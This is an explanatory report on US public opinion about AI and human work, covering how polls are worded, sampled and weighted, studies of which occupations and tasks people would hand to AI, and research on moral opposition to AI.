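# Public opinion on keeping humans central to thinking and work, and how it may shape AI regulation

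## What surveys ask about AI and human work, and how to read them

Pollsters now ask not only whether people like artificial intelligence (AI), but also whether humans should keep doing most of the thinking and work when software can write, program, diagnose illness and do a growing share of scientific research. Governments are writing rules for AI, some of which reserve particular jobs or decisions for people. Public opinion could push lawmakers to adopt more of these rules, though any influence of survey answers on legislative votes is indirect. The meaning of those answers depends on what the pollster asked, who was asked, and how the question was worded.

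Automation means AI does a job or task in place of a person, while augmentation means AI helps a person who still does the job and is responsible for it. A radiologist who checks her reading of a scan against a program's reading is using augmentation. If the hospital sends the program's reading straight to the patient, it has automated the task. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of public attitudes, more than half of them from 2023 or 2024. It reports that people tend to support AI that seems to add to human capacity, as in medical diagnosis, and to distrust AI that seems to replace human judgement. A pollster who asks only about "AI in hospitals" leaves each respondent to guess whether the question means automation or augmentation.

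### Four questions that polls often mix

The question "Will AI take jobs?" measures what people expect to happen. Nearly eight in ten US adults expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, and only 6% expect it to increase them, according to Bentley University and Gallup polling reported by Semafor. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* put the share expecting fewer jobs at seven in ten. An investor who looks forward to automation and a union organiser who dreads it can both give that answer, so it doesn't show what either wants.

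Some survey questions measure people's worry about their own work. The polling firm YouGov asks working American adults twice a year how worried they are that their work could be automated within their lifetime, and Our World in Data charts the results from January 2021. People are often gloomier about the country than about themselves. In Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative*, based on a February 2026 survey, 40% expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative and 16% expected it to be positive. When asked about the effect on themselves, 31% expected it to be negative and 23% positive.

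Questions about whether AI should do a task measure preferences, and they come closest to the subject of human work. Someone can be quite sure that driverless taxis are coming, have no job at stake, and still want a human driver. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* draws on a March 2026 survey of 2,500 adults about tasks ranging from driving a taxi to analysing military intelligence. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that people are comfortable with AI as a tool but much less comfortable with AI that makes decisions about them.

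Questions about whether government should act measure demand for policy. In March 2026, 74% of adults said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% eleven months earlier, while 13% said it was doing enough (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% said that government had done "too little". Neither question mentions jobs, so respondents who want more regulation may be thinking of children's safety, privacy or data centres. Conversely, someone who would never accept an AI teacher may think that schools should decide the issue without a law.

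The four answers are somewhat correlated. CBS News found that people who expect AI to reduce jobs are more likely than others to want restrictions on it. But the correlation is too weak to infer one answer from another, and the most common mistake in commentary is to treat a forecast ("eight in ten expect job losses") as a demand ("eight in ten want job losses prevented").

### Who answers

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pollsters draw one by dialling random telephone numbers, as Quinnipiac does, or by writing to random postal addresses and inviting residents to join a standing panel, which is roughly how Pew, Gallup, Annenberg and Ipsos recruit. Members of an opt-in panel sign themselves up, so nobody knows how likely any given person was to join. YouGov, which also conducts the surveys for CBS News, describes its panel as opt-in.

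How much this matters depends on the size of the share being measured. Roser (2026) gives an example in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to its probability-based panel, only 3% did. Some people in opt-in panels answer carelessly or insincerely, and this mostly distorts estimates of rare opinions. If one respondent in ten picks yes or no at random, a belief that 3% of people hold will show up at about 8%, while one that 64% hold will show up at about 63%. An opt-in poll can therefore be a fair guide to a large majority on AI but a poor guide to a small minority, such as the people who want AI development to go faster.

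No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters correct for the differences by weighting. If graduates are 40% of adults but 60% of respondents, the pollster counts each graduate as two-thirds of a person and each non-graduate as one and a half. CBS News and YouGov weighted their March survey by gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote. Weighting can only correct for differences the pollster has measured. People who join online panels may well be more comfortable with computers than other people of the same age and education, which could bias a survey about AI.

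### The margin of error, worked through

Weighting also increases random error, because when an answer counts one and a half times, any chance variation in it is magnified too. A recent poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, shows how large this effect can be. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 2,140 interviews and a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 2.9 percentage points.

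For an answer near 50%, the textbook margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n), where n is the number of respondents. With n = 2,140, the margin is 2.1 points. A simple random sample with a margin of 2.9 points would have n = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.029², or about 1,140. The 2,140 interviews therefore provide about as much information as 1,140 would in a simple random sample. Statisticians call the ratio of these two sample sizes, about 1.9 here, the design effect.

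Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* reports 1,320 respondents for a summer 2026 survey, with a design effect of 1.67 and a margin of error of 3.48 points. Readers can use these figures to check the method. The textbook formula gives a margin of 2.70 points for 1,320 people, and multiplying that by the square root of 1.67 gives 3.49, close to the published margin.

Sampling error matters more for subgroups. For 700 of AP-NORC's respondents, perhaps the supporters of one party, the textbook margin is 3.7 points. If the same design effect applies to them, the true margin is about 5 points, and the margin on the difference between two groups of that size is about 7. A reported five-point gap between young and old, or between men and women, may therefore be due to chance. These margins cover only sampling error, and in polls on AI the largest other error comes from the question itself.

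### What wording does to an answer

Several pollsters asked Americans in September 2026 about the speed of AI development. In an AP-NORC poll that offered three answers, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About three weeks earlier, Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, described a poll of 1,502 registered voters in which only half said that AI was moving too fast. That poll was commissioned by a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against, so the sponsor's sympathies are unlikely to explain the lower figure. Sampling error cannot explain the 14-point gap either. The two polls covered different populations (all adults and registered voters) and asked the question separately, and the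 published percentages do not show which of these differences produced the gap.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead asked what AI companies in the United States *should do*. Given four options, 30% of respondents said companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. In total, 77% favored something slower than the present course, 13 points more than the share who answered "too fast" in AP-NORC's survey.

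In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% would stop AI development. But more than two-thirds of voters polled by Data for Progress agreed with a proposal in Congress to pause advanced AI development until guardrails exist and to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual work, as Common Dreams reported in September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, reports that Americans want to slow development "but not stop it". Differences in the questions help explain these results. Quinnipiac offered stopping and slowing down as separate options, so people who would have liked either had to choose. Data for Progress asked about a single proposal, and a person whose first choice is to slow down may well prefer a pause to nothing. A policy can therefore get more support on its own than against alternatives, and a campaigner can honestly quote whichever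 figure is larger.

Two Fox News polls are easier to compare because both surveyed registered voters, only a few weeks apart. The December 2025 poll offered two options, a careful approach to manage risks or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten chose the careful approach. The January 2026 poll offered three options, and Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* gives 60% for "too quickly", about 30% for the right pace and 6% for too slowly. If everybody in the 60% would also have chosen the careful approach, then so would about half of the remaining voters. The two-option question counts that half as cautious because they dislike the sound of "rapid", although they have no complaint about the present pace.

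A middle option has a similar effect on questions about mood. In June 2026, Pew asked whether the growing use of AI makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both; 37% chose the middle answer and only 9% were mainly excited. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 34% said more good. Excitement and expected benefit are not quite the same, but much of the gap between 9% and 34% must come from lukewarm people who had no middle answer to choose in Quinnipiac's poll.

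### An experiment on the language used for AI

Comparing polls always leaves doubt about why their results differ, because several things change at once. A survey experiment shows randomly chosen respondents different information or wording, so any systematic difference in their answers must come from what they saw. A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. For example, respondents choose between two rules for AI in hospitals that vary at random in their cost, their enforcement and whether they require a doctor's signature. If rules with the signature requirement win 58% of their contests and rules without it win 42%, the requirement raises a rule's chance of being chosen by 16 percentage points, averaged over the other features. This method suits research on regulation well because real laws also combine several provisions and carry costs. Biały and colleagues found that only 12.4%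 of their 251 studies relied on survey experiments, while nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys.

Critics of AI coverage have long complained about anthropomorphic language, which attributes human capacities to software by saying that a model "thinks", "decides" or "hallucinates". They suspect that it inflates the public's idea of what AI can do and feeds fears about jobs. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this suspicion in an experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited US residents between January and May 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept 815 of 900 responses after dropping participants who failed a reading test.

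Each participant answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages drawn from real articles. The articles were about either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or recommendation systems like those that choose videos for viewers. The researchers edited each set into two versions with the same content, one in anthropomorphic language and one without it. For example, some participants read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group of 97 people read unedited warnings about catastrophic risks from AI.

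The questions on work separated what participants expected from what they preferred, which few polls do. Participants said whether AI would equal or surpass human doctors in 10 to 20 years, and then whether they would prefer an AI system to a human doctor. They answered the same two questions about teachers, as well as questions about whether AI would replace human experts and human interaction in general. Other questions covered blame for harm, loss of human control, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society, bringing the total to 13 outcomes.

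Hou and colleagues analysed the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypotheses that the language had an effect and that it had none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can provide evidence for no effect. With both technologies pooled, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on the question about teachers. Describing a program as a thinker during a single session seems to have very little effect.

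People who read the warnings became more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a shift) and less confident in safety testing (about 37). But on the combined measure of AI replacing human work, the data favoured no change by a factor of seven. People's views about doctors and teachers may be more settled than their general mood about AI. Or those answers may not have moved because articles on catastrophe contain little about classrooms and clinics. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The warning group was also small, and the researchers compared its members only with their own earlier answers. Prolific's participants are not typical of Americans in age or education, and a single session is a poor guide to the effect of years of headlines.

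### Whether people hold these opinions at all

All of this supports the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 argument that many people have no real view on most policy questions and make one up when an interviewer asks. AI seems to fit that argument well because it is technical and changes monthly. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys by the research organisation GovAI, found that public awareness was uneven and the evidence on sentiment mixed. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one of the first detailed national surveys on AI in 2018, years before the public had chatbots to try, and published it in 2019. Of their 2,000 American respondents, 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it.

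To test whether people were just guessing when asked about AI, Roser compared the most general AI question in five recent US surveys, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos. All five used probability samples and published their wording. The proportions varied a good deal, but in every survey more people were negative than positive. Strong feelings were also more often negative in the Ipsos survey, where 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". If respondents were guessing, five differently worded questions would be unlikely to produce the same lean.

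The "not sure" answers offer another way to test for made-up opinions. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports a February 2026 poll that offered "not sure" as an option. In that poll, 63% said too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. AP-NORC's figures were 64%, 27% and 8%, with almost nobody left over. The "too fast" shares are nearly identical, while the other two differ more. The polls were seven months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people without a view tend to say "about right" when pressed for an answer, and that made-up answers don't explain the majority for "too fast".

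The objection that survey respondents know too little about AI is also weaker than it was. Rutgers University estimates that 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Using a chatbot gives people some basis for answering when a pollster asks whether AI should do a colleague's job, though it doesn't teach them how to regulate AI.

A stable national total doesn't show that individuals hold firm views, though defenders of the polls sometimes cite it as evidence. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that the share more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. That share could hold steady even if many people changed their answers, as long as equal numbers moved each way. To rule this out, pollsters would have to report how often the same people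 give the same answer a year later. The five surveys also agree only on the direction of feeling about AI in general. A person can be sincerely uneasy about AI and have no view, until asked, on whether a licensed human should sign off on a prescription.

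## Which jobs people would hand over to AI

People with no settled view of AI in general may still have one about AI in a particular job, such as a priest's. For *Performance or Principle*, an October 2025 working paper, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked Americans about 940 occupations, one at a time, to separate two reasons for opposing AI in a job. A performance-based objection rests on the belief that AI does the job worse or at greater cost, so it should fade as AI improves. For example, a patient who refuses a surgical robot because it might slip should drop that objection once the robot's record is better than the surgeon's. A principle-based objection remains even if AI does the job better and more cheaply. A widow might object in this way if she wants a priest at the funeral, however good the software's sermon.

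If voters want humans kept in a job only because they think AI is bad at it, support for a law reserving that job for humans will fade as they change their minds about the AI. A law they support on principle could stay popular however good the technology gets.

### Two ratings for each of 940 occupations

Friis and Riley surveyed 2,357 US adults, using quotas to match the census. They took the occupations from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs and their tasks. Each participant rated ten occupations chosen at random, which produced 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation. Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) describe the procedure in *Morally Repugnant AI?*, a university seminar on Friis and Riley's paper. Participants read a job's official title and description and said whether, given what AI can do now, it should help workers with the core tasks (augmentation) and whether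 it should take over those tasks completely (automation). Then they imagined an AI that outperformed humans at the core tasks for much less money, and rated their support again.

A majority of raters supported automation in 30.0% of occupations with AI as it was, and in 58.3% with better and cheaper AI. Support for augmentation was 94–96%, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*. The paper's main claim, based on the near-doubling for automation, is that most resistance to AI depends on how capable people think it is. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* repeats this claim.

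These percentages don't quite support that claim. At first, 70% of occupations lacked majority support for automation. When the AI was described as superior, that share fell to 42%, which means about 40% of the occupations that had lacked a majority gained one and 60% did not. Support may have risen in many of the remaining occupations without reaching half, which would mean performance mattered there too, but a count of majorities can't show this.

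The percentages are shares of occupations, so a job with a few thousand workers counts as much as one with millions. They are also more reliable than the result for any single job. With 25 raters per job, the margin of error on a job's support is about 20 percentage points, so a job with 60% support and one with 45% may not really differ. The published confidence interval for the first figure, 27.1% to 33.0%, matches the standard formula for 940 yes-or-no results if each result is treated as certain.

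### The jobs that stay off limits

Friis and Riley wrote a seven-item scale to measure moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI in a job is wrong in principle, however well the AI performs. One item stated that the job "should remain off-limits to machines" no matter how advanced AI becomes. Another asked whether the respondent would feel betrayed to learn that AI was used in it. Averaging the items gives a score from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists the scores of ten occupations from the two ends of the scale.

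| Highest repugnance scores | Lowest repugnance scores |
|---|---|
| Clergy (5.91) | File clerks (2.17) |
| Childcare workers (5.86) | Search marketing strategists (2.31) |
| Marriage and family therapists (5.64) | Transportation planners (2.38) |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers (5.62) | Switchboard operators (2.52) |
| Athletes (5.52) | Biostatisticians (2.54) |

The researchers called a job morally repugnant to automate only if the whole 95% confidence interval of its average score lay above 4. They called it permissible to automate if the whole interval lay below 4, and ambivalent if the interval included 4. About 12% of occupations (some 113) counted as repugnant to automate, including artists, funeral directors, carers, therapists and clergy.

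The 12% figure depends partly on how many people rated each job. If a job's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, which would be ordinary on a seven-point scale, then with 25 raters the confidence interval extends about 0.7 points either side of the average, and the job has to average roughly 4.7 to count as repugnant. More raters would narrow the intervals and move jobs out of the ambivalent group in both directions. So 12% is the share of jobs for which this survey could demonstrate a moral objection, and the share that people on average lean towards protecting is probably larger.

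Moral unease about AI in general is much more common. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 59.4% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". Few of them were probably thinking of routine jobs such as file clerk. A person may believe that AI will cross some moral line and still find nothing wrong with automating most of the jobs on a list.

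Friis and Riley also mapped occupations by how morally acceptable people find automating them and by what AI can already do. School psychologists and fraud examiners fall in what they call "moral friction zones", where AI can do the work but people object to its use. Cashiers and conveyor operators fall in "latent zones", where people would accept automation but AI can't yet do the work. In the remaining occupations, acceptance and capability match. For example, people see nothing wrong with automating data entry, and software does it well. Disputes over rules that reserve work for humans seem most likely in the friction zones, because employers there could gain from automation that the public opposes.

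The jobs that the public resists handing over to AI tend to pay more and employ disproportionately many women and White workers. Friis and Riley conclude that if public opinion decided which jobs survive, it would widen economic and racial inequality but somewhat narrow the gap between the sexes.

One weakness of the study is that it measures opinion by occupation, while people often accept AI for some tasks within an occupation and not for others. Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals about their own use of generative AI. One academic would let it pick out the key points for a lecture but not write the whole lecture, because the result "wouldn't be my contribution". If asked whether AI should take over the core tasks of a university teacher, this academic would have to give one answer for both.

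### What workers say about their own tasks

Between January and May 2025, Stanford researchers asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about individual tasks they knew from their own jobs (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025, *Future of Work with AI Agents*). The resulting database, WORKBank, covers 844 tasks, all of which a person can do on a computer. Workers first talked through their work in a recorded interview and considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared for their job. They then rated how much they would want an AI system to do each one if it could do the whole task, from 1 ("not at all") through 3 ("moderately") to 5 ("entirely").

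The average answer was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks, which Shao and colleagues count as a positive attitude. They could have chosen a different cutoff, because the scale has no negative half and even a worker who answers 2 wants the AI to do the task "slightly". Most tasks averaged between 2 and 4, with only 7% at 4 or more and 6% at 2 or less.

Workers most want to hand over clerical tasks. Tax preparers gave scheduling appointments with clients the highest possible score for wanting it automated. Payroll clerks would hand over corrections to past pay, and web developers would hand over backing up files. The most common reason, given in 69% of favourable responses, was to free up time for more valuable work. Editors want to write their own articles and graphic designers want to create their own layouts, so these tasks ranked near the bottom of the list. In arts, design and media, only 17.1%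 of tasks scored above 3. One art director was happy for AI to make the workflow less tedious but wanted "no content creation" from it.

The lowest-scoring tasks are not all creative. Ticket agents gave tracing lost baggage a 1.5, one of the two lowest scores. Their experience with angry passengers may have taught them something outsiders don't know, but the score may also be due to chance. The project collected about 7,000 ratings, so a typical task has at most eight. After adjusting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, Shao and colleagues report that only 5% of the variation in ratings is between tasks. The rest is between people rating the same task. With eight raters per task, only about 30% of the variation in average scores would therefore come from differences between the tasks, and the rest from who happened to answer.

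To address this worry, Shao and colleagues reran the analysis on 238 tasks where the raters agreed with each other and the average rating was far from the overall mean. The between-task share rose to about 40%, but selecting tasks this way was bound to raise it. The broad pattern, with clerical chores at one end and creative work at the other, fits the sector figures and the interviews, but the rank of any one task deserves little weight.

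The reasons for resistance look much like those in the Harvard study. In the interviews, 28% of workers expressed fear or another negative feeling about AI in their work. Of these, 45% doubted that AI was accurate, capable or reliable, which is a performance-based objection, 23% feared losing their jobs, and 16% objected to its lack of human qualities, such as a personal touch or creative control. In the ratings, workers tended to be less willing to automate a task the more they enjoyed it (a correlation of −0.28) and the more they worried about job loss (−0.22), though both correlations are weak.

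Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI specialists judge what AI could do with each task. About 32% of the tasks were in what the paper calls the "red light" zone, where AI is capable but workers don't want it, and 43% were in the "green light" zone, where AI is capable and workers do want it. Start-ups do not seem to choose tasks based on what workers want. The researchers matched companies backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks their products serve, and 41% of the matches were to tasks that workers had little wish to automate. The specialists' ratings describe AI in early 2025. AI has improved quickly since then, so the red light zone has probably grown, because AI can now do more of the tasks that workers want to keep.

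Workers and specialists also rated how much human involvement each task needs, on a five-level scale from none to essential. Stanford SALT Lab's project page, *Future of Work with AI Agents*, reports that workers chose a higher level than the specialists on 47.5% of tasks, and a level two steps higher on 16.4%. An equal partnership between person and machine was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. The researchers call these the levels workers *desire*, but they asked how much collaboration would be *needed* to do the task effectively. Part of the gap may therefore be a disagreement about facts, which better AI could close.

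WORKBank doesn't show that workers consent to being replaced. A tax preparer who wants to automate her scheduling expects to spend the time she saves on tax returns, and to be paid for it. Friis and Riley asked about automating all the core tasks of a job at once, and most of their respondents didn't hold the job in question. Someone may gladly let AI do all the core tasks of a stranger's job but only the filing in his own. WORKBank's sample also doesn't represent workers as a whole, since it came from Prolific, LinkedIn and the freelance site Upwork, and leans young.

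### AI that helps and AI that decides

People are much stricter about letting AI make decisions about a person. In July 2026, Rutgers University researchers surveyed 5,154 adults for the National AI Opinion Monitor about AI in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call without human supervision in any of these. *Rutgers researchers find broad adoption of AI in N.J* (ROI-NJ, 2025) gave 7–9% for the same kinds of decision in New Jersey alone. Letting AI assist is more popular, at 34% for hiring and 26% for parole, but between 45% and 54% said AI should not be used in these decisions at all.

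That last figure is hard to reconcile with the 94–96% support for augmentation in the Harvard study. Fewer than 44% of Rutgers' respondents would let AI either assist or decide in hiring. Rutgers used an opt-in online sample, but that could hardly explain so large a gap. The respondents' point of view is a likelier cause. People who read a description of a personnel manager's duties may picture an office worker using a helpful program, while people asked about who gets hired may picture themselves as the applicant. Most people can therefore support AI assistance across occupations and still oppose AI in hiring decisions, the part of a personnel manager's job that matters most to others. Laws on automated decisions address a point of view closer to the applicant's. About three-quarters of Rutgers' respondents also want employers, companies and schools to disclose when AI evaluates someone.

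An experiment by Kirk Bansak and Elisabeth Paulson, published in 2024, suggests that better performance would change some of these answers. Search Engine Journal's *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI Taking Search Marketers’* reports that 9,000 participants chose between a human and an algorithm to approve a loan or to decide whether a defendant should be released before trial. The conjoint experiment varied the decision-makers' performance, so the researchers could allow for it. With performance held equal, people preferred the human by only 4.3 percentage points for loans and 7.6 for pretrial release. This preference is far weaker than the one Rutgers found, which must be partly because Bansak and Paulson offered no third option in which AI advises and a human decides.

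Beliefs about competence mattered more. Among participants who thought algorithms did better at these decisions, 56% chose the algorithm for pretrial release and 54% for loans. Among those who thought humans did better, 63% and 59% chose the human. Search Engine Journal infers that the preference for humans is simply a result of these beliefs, but the beliefs were not randomly assigned, and people who dislike the idea of a machine judge may for that reason decide that machines judge badly. Also, more than four in ten of those who rated algorithms higher still chose the human.

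### Has acceptance grown as AI improved?

If most objections to AI are about its performance, people should grow more willing to accept it as it improves. AI has improved greatly since 2023, and the yearly Bentley-Gallup survey covers those years and includes a figure for trust in 2023. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that two years of warming attitudes have ended.

| Share of US adults | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
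|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 21% | 31% | 27% |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years | 75% | 73% | 79% |

The share of adults who think AI does more harm than good rose most among those under 30, from 36% to 47% in a year. Among all adults, the increase came mostly from people who had seen equal harm and good. That group is now 52%, down from 56% in Gallup's 2024 report, *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*. Only 9% see more good than harm.

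None of these questions is about whether AI should do a job, so the survey is not direct evidence against Friis and Riley. Someone can think that AI does society more harm than good and still see no need for a human to file documents. But if people were reluctant mainly because of AI's performance, three years of rapid progress should have made the public more positive than it was in 2023. Its views on harm have not changed.

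Many people seem to have noticed that AI is advancing quickly, but their views on whether it beats a person at a given task have barely changed. Quinnipiac University Poll found in March 2026 that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, and in Gallup's survey 70% called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI. In 2023 about two-thirds of Americans said that AI was worse than people at driving a car, giving medical advice and recommending whom to hire. By 2026 the share had fallen seven points for driving and five for medical advice, and had not changed for hiring. Nearly all of those who changed their minds now say that AI does about as well as people, not better. Using AI often doesn't seem to make people much better informed about it either. When Rutgers had people judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right,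 against an average of 48%, which is about what they would have got by guessing.

Much of the performance argument therefore still holds. Friis and Riley told participants to imagine an AI that outperforms humans, but for most tasks only a minority of the public believes that such an AI exists. Acceptance can hardly have risen because of better performance that most people don't perceive. If the argument is right, there will be a delay, possibly a long one, between AI becoming able to do a task and people letting it do so.

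People may also be less willing to hand over jobs than their answers about the imagined AI suggest. The same participants answered both questions, one after the other, and the second differed only in stating that the AI was now better and cheaper. Someone who wants to seem reasonable will feel some pressure to change their answer. The scenario, as Downes and colleagues quote it, doesn't mention who gets the savings or what happens to the people who held the job. It also combines quality with cost, so the results can't show which of them changed people's minds.

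A low score for moral repugnance doesn't guarantee that people will like the result when AI does the job. Advertising offers a rough check, since Americans can already see AI at work there. Search marketing strategists had one of the lowest repugnance scores, 2.31. Yet in Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026), 79% had recently seen advertisements that looked AI-made, and 49% viewed businesses' use of AI in advertising negatively, while 19% viewed it positively. The check is rough because designing a search campaign isn't the same work as drawing an advertisement. People may also dislike these advertisements because they are ugly, which would be another objection based on performance.

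In May 2026, Chan and Kurtis registered an experiment, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, that should give better evidence on hypothetical choices. They plan to ask roughly 1,500 US adults how much AI would have to improve performance, equal treatment or cost before respondents would accept it in roles such as judge or weapons operator. They will also use a donation task with real money to check whether respondents act on what they say.

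The third possibility is that other worries grew faster than confidence in AI's abilities. Between 2025 and 2026, as the share seeing more harm than good rose by eight points, the share expecting job losses rose by six and trust in businesses fell by four. Businesses were unpopular for other reasons too. In Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), eight in ten said that companies had raised prices more than necessary to increase their profits. People who believe that will not be much impressed by an AI that does a job at lower cost. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who feel angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in summer 2026. It also found that 48% of daily users say they are worried about AI, almost the same as the 50% among all adults. Daily users can see that AI works, so their worry is probably about something other than its abilities.

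Fear of unemployment doesn't fit neatly into the division between performance-based and principle-based objections. By definition it counts as principle-based, because it doesn't fade as AI gets better. But a worker can fear for his wages without thinking data entry is sacred, and he would score low on the repugnance scale. His objection also gets stronger as AI improves, because AI threatens his job only if it can do the work. Progress in AI therefore weakens performance-based objections while strengthening fear of unemployment. Which effect is larger may depend on how many people lose work and who compensates them.

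Of the three explanations, the growth of other worries best accounts for the turn between 2025 and 2026, since the public's estimate of AI's abilities rose, if anything. That estimate changed slowly, which explains why there was so little goodwill to offset the worries. A direct test would be to repeat Friis and Riley's first question, about AI as it currently is, with a fresh sample. If AI's performance is the main obstacle, the 30% should rise towards 58% as people come to believe that AI is better. If fear for jobs dominates, the figure should stall or fall, and the change should appear first for clerks and cashiers, whose work almost nobody thinks it immoral to automate.

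## Why some people want humans kept in work even if AI does it better

A guaranteed income would satisfy a clerk who opposes automation only because he fears for his wages, but some people would still object, even if AI did the work better. Some think certain uses of AI are wrong whatever the results, and some get things from their job that money can't replace. A person can hold one of these views without the other. A retired nurse may think robot nursing is wrong even though she has no job to lose. A programmer may love writing code but see nothing immoral in software that writes it for him.

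### Opposition that no benefit would change

Psychologists say that people moralise a technology when they judge it as right or wrong instead of weighing its costs and benefits. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues measured how far Americans moralise AI in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of four studies. They began with 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024, according to Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), which reprints a summary of the work. Headlines moralised AI slightly more than vaccines and genetically modified food, and the sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. However, headlines only reflect what editors chose to print, and their moral language can be about a student who cheats with a chatbot rather than the chatbot itself.

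The surveys are better evidence of public opinion. The team asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. The share who opposed a use outright ranged from 6% to 44%, depending on the use.

The team then tested whether anything could change the opponents' minds, as psychologists had already done with genetically modified food. In a 2016 study, Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin asked opponents of such food whether they would ban the technology no matter how great its benefits and how small its risks. Saying yes is called consequence insensitivity. Researchers can also ask whether doing the thing a little is as wrong as doing it a lot (quantity insensitivity), and whether it would be wrong even in a country where everybody accepts it (universalism). Someone who only weighs costs against benefits should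 say no to at least the first two questions.

Most opponents of AI gave the moral answer on all three measures. Because some uses had few opponents, the number of absolute opponents, who object whatever the consequences, varies a lot by use. If just over half of the opponents of every use are absolute, they make up about 3% of adults for the least opposed use and 22% for the most opposed. In the 2016 study of genetically modified food, 64% of Americans were opposed and 71% of those were absolute, or about 45% of adults. An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that a majority of opponents were insensitive to risks and benefits for AI art, companionship and legal AI, but not for the fourth use it covered. Michael Inzlicht, one of the researchers, stressed that moralisers are a minority "despite how loud they are" when he introduced a follow-up essay, Oldemburgo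 de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026).

People who object morally to one use of AI also tend to object to the others. In the team's statistical model, a single underlying factor best explained the answers about different uses. The researchers conclude that people have a general moral feeling about AI and find reasons for it afterwards. They also found that people who objected morally usually gave practical reasons. According to the summary on Marginal Revolution, someone who offers three reasons against AI, each of which fails under mild scrutiny, is expressing a feeling.

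The model doesn't fully support that conclusion. A single factor means that people hostile to one use of AI tend to be hostile to the others, but it doesn't show whether the feeling or the reasons came first. Distrust of the companies that make AI would produce the same pattern, and that distrust can be based on evidence. A general feeling also doesn't explain why opposition ranges from 6% to 44% depending on the use, or why Friis and Riley's respondents would keep AI out of the clergy but not out of filing. Differences between the uses must explain much of what people object to, even if the factor helps explain who objects.

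Refusing to weigh consequences isn't always a mistake. Many people would reject the sale of votes without calculating its effects, and a defendant may think that only a person has the right to send him to prison, however accurate the software is. Inzlicht writes that Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that an absolute objection to AI could be reasonable, and then asks whether it is.

### Does a stated refusal predict what people do?

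Another version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* describes a test of whether moral opposition affects behaviour. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues invited participants from their original survey back 75 or 573 days later and gave them a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. A moralisation score one standard deviation higher in the original survey predicted 42% less use of AI.

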